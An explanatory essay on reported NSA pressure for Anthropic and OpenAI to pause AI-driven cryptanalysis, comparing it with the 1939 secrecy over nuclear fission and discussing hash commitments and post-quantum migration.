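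The same Reuters sources said that the agency was considering permanent rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would get a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. In 1981 cryptographers agreed to show the agency their papers, but they kept the right to do the research and publish it. Under the new proposals, a foreign cryptographer could lose access to their own discovery if the government classified it.

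According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA was responding to these reports when it denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI. A pause in one branch of mathematics need not slow AI as a whole, so the denial and the reports could both be accurate. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

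Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts secrecy about particular findings but opposes slowing the research. She wants companies to disclose dangerous results carefully, so that defenders have time to respond. She argues that cryptography became strong through open inquiry and repeated attack, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She warns that if Americans stop looking, their adversaries may still find the same weaknesses. She also expects AI to help designers learn how much effort an attack requires. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

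The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the point about foreign rivals more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." But the agency's intelligence officials reportedly also worried that China might steal the companies' work. That worry supports a pause, because spies cannot steal a result that nobody has found. A pause therefore makes more sense if American companies are far ahead and badly protected than if foreign laboratories are about to make the same discoveries.

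One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. This is a rough guide at best, because a laboratory with an equally capable model would still have to apply it to the right problem.

A pause could also cover too much. Users are already leaving the older systems, so defenders would learn little of use from further attacks on them. Defenders have much more to gain from attacks on the replacements, since a flaw found in 2026 would be easier to fix than one found after everyone had switched. If the NSA wants a pause, it therefore has a reason to let companies keep testing the new systems while they hold back work on the old ones.

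### How closely the case resembles 1939

In March 1939, teams in Paris and at Columbia made the same neutron measurements within days of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI also worked separately, but they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find them too, and secrecy would provide only a short delay. If they found different weaknesses, that would still suggest that capable models can find weaknesses quite readily. A short delay is more useful than it was in 1939, though, because users can replace their systems in that time.

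The companies could also agree to stay quiet more easily than the physicists could. Szilard and Joliot lived in different countries, and no government could speak for both laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI told the same government, which could see both sets of findings and reassure each company that the other would stay quiet. It had no such influence over laboratories in China. Physicists who wrote to their governments in 1939 helped to start secret weapons projects, whereas the companies' reports led to a public warning within months. But the NSA is a code-breaking agency, and outsiders can't check whether it will use what it learned to read other people's messages.

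Szilard wanted to hide both the measurement and the fact that a chain reaction was possible. Feasibility had been the bomb project's most valuable secret, but the companies disclosed it because users who hear nothing have no reason to act. Even a careful warning gives attackers some help. Valsorda, for example, used the NSA's recommended replacements to narrow down which systems were probably affected.

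A determined reader may need very little information to uncover a secret. In late November, Charles Hoskinson, who knew about Anthropic's lattice paper in advance, posted a hash of its title, a digital fingerprint that would later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess titles until one matched. The text of the whole paper would have been far harder to guess from its hash. Used properly, hashes can protect researchers' claims to a discovery while they keep it secret. This problem troubled the physicists, who relied on journal records and sealed envelopes. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the discovery works without revealing it.

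The companies' secrecy can also end once users have replaced the weak systems, because publishing the methods will then endanger only old messages that still matter. Szilard's plan had no such end point. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems off the weak encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but they have not said when they will publish. Other organisations may take much longer, and each delay gives the companies a reason to keep withholding the methods.

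The main post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace current encryption, may not last either. They rely on structured lattices, and Aaronson writes that Anthropic's public result undermines the assumption that such problems are fundamentally hard for quantum computers, although the attack is impractical. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change systems quickly as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one system. If an organisation can switch within weeks, it needs very little secrecy from the people who find the next weakness.
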